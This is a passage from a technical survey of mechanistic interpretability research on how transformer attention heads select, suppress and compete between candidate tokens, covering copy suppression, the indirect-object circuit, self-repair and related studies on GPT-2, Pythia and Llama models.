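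Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that, in a softmax transformer with a fixed vocabulary, every attention weight shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens $n$ grows. This happens because the difference $\delta$ between a head's highest and lowest scores is bounded, and no weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$. They also measured $\delta$ in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.82 across those of Gemma 7B. A head with a spread of 5.69 can put at most 7% of its weight on any one of 4,000 positions, but up to 95% on one position in a prompt of 15 tokens. Heads differ a great deal, though. The widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, which allows 99.8% on one position even in the long file.

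A head with diffuse attention may still have ranked the candidates correctly. Mohsenvand trained networks to find the largest item in sets of at most 16. One version, which used soft weighting, was right on only 42% of sets with 4,096 items. With the same trained parameters at zero temperature, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring item, it was right on at least 99.96%. But Veličković and colleagues warn that on larger inputs an ordinary softmax head may give the wrong item the highest score, and zero temperature would then put all the weight on that item.

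In ordinary use, attention heads range from focusing on a single token to spreading their weight over many. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that attention in GPT-2 has an average entropy of 2.01 nats and an effective support of 11.4 tokens, meaning that roughly 11 tokens share the weight. The first token alone receives 42% of it. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes "rigid" heads, whose entropy stays near zero for every query, from "dynamic" heads, whose entropy changes with the query. According to *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), models trained on longer sequences have sharper attention at every test length.

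But a head that always attends to the first token also has low entropy, so low entropy does not show that a head is choosing between candidates. *SSA* (2025) traces some failures of in-context learning to inputs of unusually large magnitude, which make attention collapse onto a single token whether or not that token is relevant.

### Training slows before one token wins

*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines mathematically whether training pushes attention all the way to a single winner in a transformer with one attention layer and a decoder that predicts the next token. The analysis assumes very long inputs, no information about word order, and a decoder that learns much faster than the attention layer.

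They call a context token distinct if it occurs with only one possible next token, and common if it occurs with several, as "the" does. They proved that attention scores rise for distinct tokens during training. The score of a common token falls, at least when there is only one such token. Among distinct tokens that point to the same next token, the most frequent one pulls away from the others. Let $R$ be the ratio of the leader's total attention weight to a rival's, and $z$ the leader's attention score. Then

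$$R(t)^2 - 1 = \left(R(0)^2 - 1\right) e^{2\,(z(t)-z(0))}$$

Suppose the leader occurs twice as often as the rival, so $R$ starts at 2. $R$ reaches 4.8 when the leader's score has risen by 1, and 12.8 when it has risen by 2. If $R$ kept growing at this pace, one token would soon have nearly all the weight.

The leading token does not take all the attention, because the gradient that drives its growth is proportional to the decoder's prediction error, which shrinks as the decoder learns. After about $2K \ln M/\eta$ training steps, where $K$ is the number of possible next tokens, $M$ the vocabulary size and $\eta$ the decoder's learning rate, the leader's growth slows to a logarithmic rate. The attention weights then barely change, and several tokens still share the attention. The lead never stops growing, however, so the theorem describes training runs of realistic length and not the infinite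 limit.

Tian and colleagues saw the same pattern in one-layer and three-layer transformers they trained on Wikipedia text. First-layer attention became sparse and then stopped changing, although the learning rate stayed constant. In small synthetic tests, a decoder that learned faster left attention less sparse, as the theory predicts. Full-size language models violate the theory's assumptions, most obviously the one about word order. This rivalry happens over training steps, not while the model reads a prompt, but it helps explain why trained heads often stop short of one-hot attention.

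### Tracing a head's choice to pairs of features

The attribution graphs described earlier treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why a head attends to one word and not another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit, but it doesn't show why any head attended to "Sally".

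Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. They use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few active features plus an error. A head's score, before softmax, is linear in the query vector and also linear in the key vector. If the query vector contains features $u_i$ with activations $f_i$, and the key vector contains features $v_j$ with activations $g_j$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

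$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j \left(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions and sort them by size. A score usually depends on several feature pairs. When the aunt's name is "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query pairs with a "token after Mary" feature in the key. Independently, features for the names of aunts and uncles in the query pair with similar features in the key.

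The next step is to find the heads whose scores matter. For an edge from a source feature $s$ at one position to a target feature $t$ at another, each head $h$ has a *head loading*, its share of the edge:

$$\text{loading}_h = f_s\, f_t \left(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\right) a^{h}_{ts}$$

Here $a^{h}_{ts}$ is the weight that the head at the target's position puts on the source's position. Kamath and colleagues calculate loadings only between features in adjacent layers. An edge that spans more layers can run through many different sequences of heads. If a path can go through any one of 12 heads in each layer or skip the layer, five layers allow $13^5$ routes, or about 370,000. Placing features at every layer removes this problem, but the effects that pass through MLP layers are then nonlinear, whereas with transcoders they are linear. Those parts of the graph may hold only for the particular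 prompt.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads paired name-related features in the query with "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the key. Kamath and colleagues removed those key features only from the QK circuits of these heads, which made up between 3% and 10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads. When their patterns aren't frozen, the other heads seem to start attending to "Sally" once the first heads stop, which is a form of self-repair.

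Other methods address the same question. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable dimensions instead of many feature pairs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. In one example, an edge of an attribution graph then ran through five heads instead of more than forty. On average, 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs accounted for 90% of the attribution. The sparse model is easier to interpret, but its circuits may differ from the original model's.

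### "Correct answer" features in a multiple-choice question

When asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". The attention heads that fetch the letter respond to "correct answer" features in the keys at option B. The query's bias, which is present on every prompt, raises the attention scores of keys with these features. Query features that indicate a multiple-choice answer is needed raise those scores further.

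With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Query side and key side | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query bias with "correct answer" | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| "Multiple choice" with "correct answer" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Query bias with "any option" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total score | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Share of attention among the options | 1% | 98% | 1% |

The third row helps the head attend to the options rather than the rest of the prompt, but it doesn't distinguish between them. A QK attribution at one position therefore helps explain a choice only if it differs from the attributions at the competing positions.

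Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism by steering only the key side. They lowered the "correct answer" features on the tokens for B, first alone and then while raising them on the tokens for A or for C. The model's answer shifted with the features. This is good evidence that the heads attend to whichever option's tokens carry the "correct answer" features.

It also means that the decisive step comes earlier, since one option already has the mark when the heads compare the three positions. In the graph, the mark appears to arise from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features from the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace it further because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions. It therefore remains unclear whether the model marks each option separately or whether a strong option weakens the mark on a later one.

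Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that QK attributions explain a head's scores but do not fully explain its attention pattern, which depends on how scores at different positions compete. To learn why a head attended to one position, a researcher may need to know why it did not attend to others. The data include every position and every negative term, but the researchers have no automatic way to identify the important inhibitory effects, so they look for them by hand. A search for competition that used only the largest positive terms would miss cases in which a position received less attention because a feature pair lowered its score.

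### Two sets of heads with opposite preferences

Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found two sets of attention heads that test directly whether the banana and the colour match. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question.

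Both sets of heads can attend from the colour word back to "banana". In the first set, the concordance heads, pairing yellow with banana raises the attention score and pairing red with banana lowers it. When these heads attend to "banana", their OV circuits activate a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes". In the second set, the discordance heads, red raises the score and yellow lowers it. When these heads attend to "banana", their OV circuits activate a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No".

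On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues raised one "red" feature and lowered one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No". In other tests, scaling one head's output was enough to flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads required stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of the statement, while one sign of a mismatch is enough to reject it. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

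In this account, the two sets of heads respond to the same words with opposite signs, and need no connection to each other. Recordings from them would still look like mutual inhibition, since one set is active whenever the other is quiet. To show mutual inhibition, an experimenter would have to change the output of one set alone and find a change in the attention of the other. The experiment with "red" and "yellow" features changed the input to both sets, so it could not show this.

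### Inhibition delivered through attention

One circuit does contain a separate signal that turns attention away from a candidate. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between them was 3.56 logits.

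The main steps run in this order:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it.
2. At the last word, "to", four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject of the clause.
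3. The S-inhibition heads write into the residual stream at "to". In layers 9 and 10, name-mover heads at the same position use that vector to form their queries. The altered queries match the key at "John" less well.
4. The name-mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy her name to the output.

Wang and colleagues established the third step with path patching. They replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only where it entered the name movers' queries. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

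Part of the signal from the S-inhibition heads identifies the name, so that the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs. Another part, with a larger effect, identifies a position, so that they attend less to the place where the first "John" stood, even if a different name is there. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of the earlier duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position information produced at least 88% of the reduction in the model's preference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping the position produced less than 8% of that reduction.

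This is inhibition, but it acts on a head's query and leaves the candidate's own vector, at the first "John", unchanged. The same task also involves a few heads that subtract names from the prediction directly. Repeating Mary makes the model less likely to choose her, as expected if the circuit suppresses repeated names. When the sentence "Mary had a good day" was added, the model preferred John in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% without it. Adding a third mention of John instead of a second mention of Mary gave 0.4%.

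### A narrow channel and its limits

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, worked out how the S-inhibition heads pass this signal across layers. They split each head's OV matrix into 64 parts by singular value decomposition. Each part reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i\, v_i^{\top}$$

For each part, they measured how strongly a later head's QK matrix would respond to what it wrote. The score divides the size of the matrix product by the sizes of the two matrices:

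$$CS(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert}{\lVert W_1 \rVert\, \lVert W_2 \rVert}$$

This score was too noisy to identify the known connections when applied to whole heads, but applying it to their parts showed that one or two parts dominated in each S-inhibition head. The strongest part of one head scored five standard deviations above the average. Merullo and colleagues then deleted the strongest part of each head, one head at a time, and measured the name mover's attention to the right name minus its attention to the repeated one. The deletion reduced this difference by 7% to 14% for three of the four heads and had little effect for the fourth.

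They also replaced a head's entire output with a multiple of the single direction that the dominant part writes. Scaling it one way made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, whichever names they were. The direction therefore indicates a position in the order of names. When the researchers swapped the signal between matched sentences, the average logit difference fell by 97.5%, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. The channel seems to carry most of the preference but not to determine the answer alone.

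GPT-2 uses the same heads outside the names task, mainly in lists and other places where it should not repeat itself. Merullo and colleagues therefore built a list-recall test. Each prompt lists several things to buy, such as a plate, a pear, a pen and a textbook, then repeats all but one in a different order. The model has to supply the missing one. They used lists of 3 to 20 objects, with 250 prompts for each length. As in the names task, the S-inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects.

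With more than two objects, scaling one direction could move the name mover's attention only to the first or last object. Combining one direction from each of three heads gave a three-dimensional space in which different regions directed attention to different objects. As the list grew, the regions became thinner, and at around 9 or 10 objects they began to break up. When Merullo and colleagues set the three signals by hand to values from the region for the correct object, accuracy on three objects rose from 64% to 86%. On eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four.

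The researchers used the right answer to choose the region, so the model could not use this method by itself. But the result shows that the later heads can often retrieve the right object when they receive the right pointer, so part of the model's difficulty is in setting the pointer. Even with the correct pointer, accuracy fell as lists grew. This is consistent with a channel that has too little capacity to separate many candidates, which is a different constraint from objects suppressing one another.

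### Similar heads in three other models

Wang and colleagues studied one small model. Xu tested whether heads with the same attention patterns do the same work in three larger ones: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. In each model, Xu picked the five heads that most resembled name movers and the five that most resembled S-inhibition heads, judging only by where the heads attended. Xu replaced their outputs with averages and counted how often the right name was still the most probable token. As a control, Xu did the same to ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with the average for random heads in brackets.

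| Model | Accuracy before | Name-mover pattern | S-inhibition pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | +7 (+2.7) | −33 (−4.4) |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −17 (−9.6) | −32 (−6.6) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | −18 (−0.5) | +1 (−10.6) |

In Pythia, heads that attend to the right name were not needed for the right answer. The largest drop in accuracy, 82 points, came from ablating heads that attend to the previous token. Ablating such heads in the other two models raised accuracy. The name-mover pattern does still affect Pythia's answers. When Xu ablated both sets in the table together, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the average preference reversed, from 4.00 logits for the right name to 0.47 for the repeated one.

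The +1 for OLMoE is also misleading because accuracy only reflects which name ranks first, so it missed most of the effect. Without its S-inhibition-like heads, the model usually still ranked the correct name first, but that name's lead over the repeated name fell from 3.95 logits to 0.95.

Xu also used a task much like the Jordan and Messi example. The prompt contains two people's home cities, which differ, and a question about one of the people. In Pythia, ablating the five heads that seemed to select the right city raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. These heads gave the wrong city nearly as much attention as the right one, and four of the five were mainly attention sinks. In OLMo, ablating heads chosen the same way lowered accuracy by 26.6 points.

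These results come from one trained copy of each model. Xu's prompts may also differ from Wang's in some important way, since Xu found that GPT-2 Small preferred the right name only 57% of the time. But the comparison within each model still shows that a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to what the head contributes.

The label "S-inhibition" is similarly ambiguous. Xu's test finds heads that attend to the repeated name, but it does not show whether they redirect later heads or lower the name's logit themselves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies the head in each of three Pythia models that contributes most to the model's preference for the right name over the repeated one. All three heads attend to the second mention of the repeated name, with average weights of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53, as S-inhibition heads do, but their outputs also point in a direction that lowers that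 name's logit. To show that such a head works by routing, an experimenter would have to block its effect on later queries while leaving its direct path to the output open, and then measure how much of the preference disappears.

### One-way influence between positions

None of these attention mechanisms is mutual inhibition. As at the output, softmax makes each candidate's weight depend on both scores, but neither candidate lowers the other's score. In the indirect-object circuit, the signal runs only forward, from the repeated name, "John", to the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 and then to the name movers in layers 9 and 10. "Mary" does not help turn attention away from "John". The same heads can turn attention away from "Mary" in a sentence that repeats her name, but the two names do not inhibit each other within a single prompt.

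The pointer found by Merullo and colleagues comes closest to mutual inhibition, because a stronger push away from the first name means a weaker push away from the second. But the two names share one signal, rather than each having its own signal that lowers the other's.

Attention heads cannot read from later positions, so two candidates at different positions cannot directly inhibit each other. In the multiple-choice prompt, option A could weaken the vector at option B, but B cannot affect the vector at A. Mutual inhibition is possible only after heads have copied information about both candidates to a later position, where it is combined in one vector.

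Routing is no help with candidates that already share a vector. In "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", no sport appears in the prompt. Suppose that the vector at "Jordan" contains a strong basketball component $b$ and a weaker baseball component $c$. A head that attends there with weight $a$ adds

$$a\,W_{OV}(b+c) = a\,W_{OV}\,b + a\,W_{OV}\,c$$

Choosing where to attend cannot separate two candidates at the same position, because changing the attention weight $a$ scales both sports equally. The head's OV circuit may still pass on one sport more strongly than the other, and a different head may do the reverse, just as concordance and discordance heads produce opposite outputs from the word "banana".

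## Attention heads that subtract a candidate from the prediction

Attention can exclude a candidate by not fetching it, but some heads attend to a candidate and write its negative into the residual stream, which lowers its logit. Researchers found these negative heads while studying narrow tasks. In the names task described earlier, for example, a few late heads in GPT-2 Small lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer. At first it was unclear why training would produce heads that lower the right answer's logit.

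*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained one of these heads by studying it on ordinary web text instead of a single task. The head, L10H7, is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, with both counted from zero. Layer 10 is the model's second-to-last layer.

### Copy suppression step by step

McDougall and colleagues call the head's main role copy suppression. On the text "All's fair in love and", it works like this:

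1. Earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text. Here they raise the logit of "love".
2. The residual stream at "and" now has a component that points towards "love", and this component enters L10H7's query. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV circuit writes against the token it attends to. The logit of "love" falls, and "war" gains probability.

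The head's weights fit this account. To test the second step, McDougall and colleagues built a query from the output direction of a single token and compared it with keys for the whole vocabulary. The best match was the same token's key in 95.7% of cases. To test the third step, they calculated how the head would change every logit if it attended to only one token. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell most.

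Real queries and keys contain much more than one token, so the researchers also tested the account on web text. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From that output, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the token itself, and they replaced everything else with averages. Then they measured how far the model's probabilities moved from the originals ($D_{\text{kept}}$), and how far they moved when the head's whole direct effect was replaced by its average ($D_{\text{removed}}$):

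$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

The share rose to 88.1% on the 1% of tokens where the head mattered most. The account leaves about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained, and it does not predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

Copy suppression usually improves the prediction. After "successfully stopped cocaine and", the earlier layers predict "cocaine" again, and the head lowers it in favour of the correct "alcohol". Copy suppression also explains the odd behaviour in the names task. The name-mover heads copy "Mary" towards the output, and because "Mary" occurs earlier in the sentence, L10H7 subtracts part of what they added, but not enough to change the model's answer.

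### Negative feedback

A copy-suppression head lowers the score of the leading candidate if that candidate appears earlier in the text. This is negative feedback, the opposite of winner-take-all dynamics, in which a lead reinforces itself. It is not strictly feedback, because the head cannot affect the earlier layers that made the prediction and only corrects their combined output in the residual stream.

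A small model makes the contrast clear. Suppose candidates A and B both occur in the text, and A leads B by $\Delta$ logits. The head divides all its attention between them according to the softmax of their logits, and subtracts $s$ times each one's attention weight from its logit. The new lead is

$$\Delta' = \Delta - s\,(w_A - w_B) = \Delta - s \tanh\frac{\Delta}{2}$$

The table uses $s = 1.5$. Its last column shows the effect of one layer of the mutual inhibition described earlier, which multiplies the lead by 1.3.

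| Lead before | Lead after copy suppression | Lead after mutual inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| 4.0 | 2.55 | 5.20 |

When $s$ is below 2, the head narrows every lead without reversing any, but a larger $s$ would reverse small leads. If B does not occur in the text, the head lowers only A, so B can overtake it, which is how "war" can beat "love". In both cases, A's own strength causes the head to lower A, and B's share of the probability then grows through the output softmax, without A inhibiting B.

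Most attention heads in GPT-2 Small make its output more concentrated. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 instead spreads the probability out and reduces overconfidence, which is consistent with it subtracting a candidate. Unlike the entropy neurons described earlier, which scale all the logits together, L10H7 targets one token, so it can change which token ranks first.

More recent work has found the same kind of opposition outside copying. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers then varied the signal in these core neurons by degrees. At $\lambda = 1$ it had its normal value, at $\lambda = 0$ it no longer distinguished true from false, and at $\lambda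 = -1$ it had the value from the opposite statement. Over this range, the contribution $E$ of a later component to the verdict followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ means that the component pushes harder against the verdict when the core neurons support it more strongly. Of 81 later components, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one. Those proportions do not describe the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues had picked components whose output weights strongly promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity. The straight line, fitted at three values of $\lambda$, predicted the results at two values in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range. So these components oppose the verdict in proportion to its support during normal operation, without a threshold that the signal must first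 cross.

### Self-repair when the copying heads are gone

Negative feedback also explains part of self-repair. Suppose the name movers add 3 logits to the preference for "Mary" and the negative heads subtract 1, for a total of 2. Ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with no prediction to suppress, so their contribution also drops to zero and the total is 0. The total would have been −1 if the negative heads had still subtracted 1, so the model seems to have recovered one logit, although no component has taken over the name movers' role.

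McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the real recovery happened this way. They ablated the three main name movers in GPT-2 Small and recorded how much each later head's contribution to the right answer rose. L10H7 and a second negative head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the total rise. L11H10 can also compensate for L10H7, because it has more to suppress when L10H7 has not lowered a candidate.

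Much of the remaining recovery came from backup heads. These heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, but after the ablation they attend to it more and copy it themselves. In one GPT-2 Small example from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a backup head's contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name movers were ablated.

The two numbers are equally consistent with a straight line and with a reserve head that switches on when the name movers are removed. If removing the name movers corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, the line has an intercept of 0.21 and a slope of −0.14. Only intermediate values of $\lambda$ can distinguish a line from a switch. Ahmad and colleagues tested such values on the names task and found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. This supports their view that ablation mostly reveals opposition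 that was already there, although the other three heads did not fit.

In larger models, copy suppression seems to matter less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split self-repair on the names task into exact parts. If ablated heads had been contributing $D$ logits to the right name's lead, the lead falls by

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $R$ is the suppression that disappears, $B$ is the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest copying heads set off 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from lost suppression and 0.51 from the other components. The smallest and largest of the six Pythia models they tested differed sharply:

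| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| The same, as a share of the right name's lead | 25% | 5% |
| Part of a 0.5-logit loss offset by lost suppression | about 73% | slightly over 10% |
| Fall in the lead after that loss | none (it rises by 0.05) | about 0.38 logits |

The effect also occurs when heads are degraded rather than deleted. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten copying heads in Pythia 410M at very low precision, with deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the lead fell by only 0.54.

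### Suppression develops after copying

McDougall and colleagues offered three theories of why negative heads form. The heads may limit overconfidence, which leads to a high loss when the model is wrong. They may correct earlier layers that copy too much. Or they may compensate for GPT-2's use of the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, which tends to make a token predict itself. The last theory cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still show copy suppression, though in a weaker form.

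Studies of models during training have since given some support to the second theory. *Copying Before Suppression* followed Pythia models as they learned the names task and found a period in which they do worse than chance. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia 160M scores the right name above the repeated one on only 32% of prompts, even though its predictions of ordinary text are improving. By then, some heads already copy the repeated name, but the head that later lowers this name's logit gives the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. That share rises to 85% over the next thousand steps.

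The researchers then put the fully trained parameters of this single head into the early model. The average preference moved from 0.75 logits in favour of the wrong name to 0.85 in favour of the right one, which is 35% of the change between the early model and the fully trained one. The same procedure produced 68% of the change in Pythia 410M and 41% in Pythia 1B. Suppression therefore develops after the copying it corrects, and a single suppressing head can reverse the preference on many prompts. This order does not prove that copying causes suppression to develop. Testing that would require altering the copying during training and checking whether suppression changes too.

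A similar sequence appears across the layers of a trained model. Gupta and colleagues applied the logit lens to the names task and found that, in the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's average lead rises above its final value and then falls back. In the 6.9B and 12B models, the lead peaks at the output. Across stages of training, the overshoot tended to be larger when suppression was stronger. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models need less correction because they copy more precisely, but this is still a hypothesis.

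### A recalled fact against a statement in the prompt

The same negative heads appear when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". For GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B, they chose 10,000 prompts for which the model gave the correct fact when the false statement was absent.

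GPT-2 scored the copied answer above the recalled one in 96% of cases when the false statement was present. The lead of "Google" over "Apple" began to grow after layer 5 and came mostly from attention, with a smaller contribution from the MLPs. Several heads in layers 7 to 10 copied the false answer. In the last layer, attention reduced the false answer's lead by about 0.8 logits.

Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, made about 70% of the total contribution in favour of the fact. Both favoured "Apple" by attending to "Google" in the false statement and lowering its logit more than any other head did. They added less to the logit of "Apple" than the average head in their layers. When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.1% to 0.65%.

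They then multiplied by five each of the two heads' attention weights from the last position to the false answer. This changed two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention weights on a prompt and raised the share of factual answers from 4% to about 50%. Changing three weights in Pythia 6.9B raised it from 30% to about 50%. The intervention shows how much influence these heads can have, but it is artificial because multiplying a weight after the softmax can push it above one, which the model could never do by itself.

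Ortu and colleagues described these heads as part of a mechanism for factual recall. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced most of the results and tested whether the heads recognise a false statement or lower any copied answer. They replaced the false statement with a true one, giving the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads lower only false answers, increasing their attention should do little harm.

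Multiplying the attention by five reduced GPT-2's factual answers to below 90%, and multiplying it by ten reduced them to below 70%. At ten times, Pythia 6.9B also fell below 70% and mostly produced "the" or "also" instead of the fact. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers of GPT-2 did not reproduce the original shift from false to true answers, so the effect is specific to these heads.

Campregher and colleagues also noticed that many subjects contain the answer, as "Microsoft Office" contains "Microsoft". This was true of 62% of the prompts for GPT-2. With ten times the attention, GPT-2 gave the fact on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. On 45% of the prompts without this hint, it gave neither the fact nor the false answer, because lowering "Google" favors whichever candidate ranks next, which may not be "Apple". In Pythia, where fewer prompts had hints, factual answers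 on prompts without hints rose from about 30% to 40%, which suggests that the larger model more often had the recalled fact ranked next.

The strength of copying also depends on wording. The table shows how often GPT-2 outputs the factual answer when the two sentences have the same form and when the first has a different form, such as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google."

| Attention to the false answer multiplied by | Same form | Different form |
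|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 4% | 22% |
| 5 | 50% | 77% |
| 10 | 53% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

A repeated sentence pattern probably makes the model copy more strongly, so overcoming that copying takes more suppression. At extreme settings, the model usually produces neither answer.

These results favour general copy suppression. The head's weights also support this explanation, since they lower most tokens in the vocabulary whether or not a statement is true. The test with true statements shows that the heads attend to and lower true answers, but not that they do so as strongly as with false ones. The heads are also more active on some topics than others. In Pythia 6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found two other heads that favour the copied answer for some kinds of question and the recalled fact for others. Their effects nearly cancel on average, so a search over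 the whole dataset would miss them.

### Keeping or reversing a sentiment

L10H7 also appears in a study of sentiment. In *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026) gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", where the right next word is one like "bad" and the likely mistake is to copy "good". They measured how much each component added to the logit of the right word minus the logit of the copied word.

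Nguyen and colleagues describe two competing mechanisms. In the first, heads L10H1 and L10H4 attend to "good" and preserve the sentiment by copying it. In the second, the transformation mechanism, head L7H5 attends to the label "Negative" and passes it to MLP layers 8 and 9, which help reverse the sentiment. L10H7 also attends to "good", but its output favours "bad", so they include it in the transformation mechanism.

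Copy suppression is a simpler explanation of L10H7's role. The head's contribution was especially strong on prompts that the model got wrong, where "good" was ahead and the head had more to suppress. The researchers also used prompts ending in "Negative: This movie is not", after which "good" becomes the right word. On these prompts, heads that had helped with "bad" tended to hurt, and vice versa. This would be expected if some heads copy the earlier adjective and others suppress it, whatever the sentence requires. The logit difference cannot confirm or rule out this explanation, because it does not distinguish promoting "bad" from lowering "good".

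Nguyen and colleagues confirmed by intervention that both mechanisms affect the answer. They reversed the sentiment more often when they either amplified what L7H5 reads from the label or flipped the sign of what L10H1 copies from "good". On sentences from film reviews, strongly amplifying L7H5 raised the share of successful reversals from under 50% to over 90%, while the model kept about as much of the original text.

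Doing both at once worked no better than amplifying L7H5 alone. The researchers attribute this to the effect of earlier layers on later ones, since L7H5 can influence L10H1 but not the reverse. The two mechanisms compete by pushing the output in opposite directions, but the experiment gives no evidence that they inhibit each other. Pythia 410M and Llama-3.2-1B had similar preserving heads but relied more on attention for the transformation.

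### A word that the prompt forbids

In the experiments so far, the model learned suppression in training, but an instruction can also call for it. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-7b-chat, an assistant model from Meta, to answer truthfully in one word but not to use a particular word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", they might forbid "California", which makes the two instructions conflict, or "Florida", which doesn't. On average, the odds of the right answer were more than 1,000 times lower when it was forbidden than when a wrong answer was.

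The final vector in this model is the sum of 1,057 components: the original token vector, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and the outputs of 32 MLP layers. Wang and colleagues took each component's output from a run in which the answer was forbidden, inserted it into the matching run in which another word was forbidden, and ranked the components by how much this lowered the odds of the answer. Inserting the top 35 together suppressed the answer as strongly as actually forbidding it did. The same effect took 36 components in the 13B version of the model and 34 in the 70B version.

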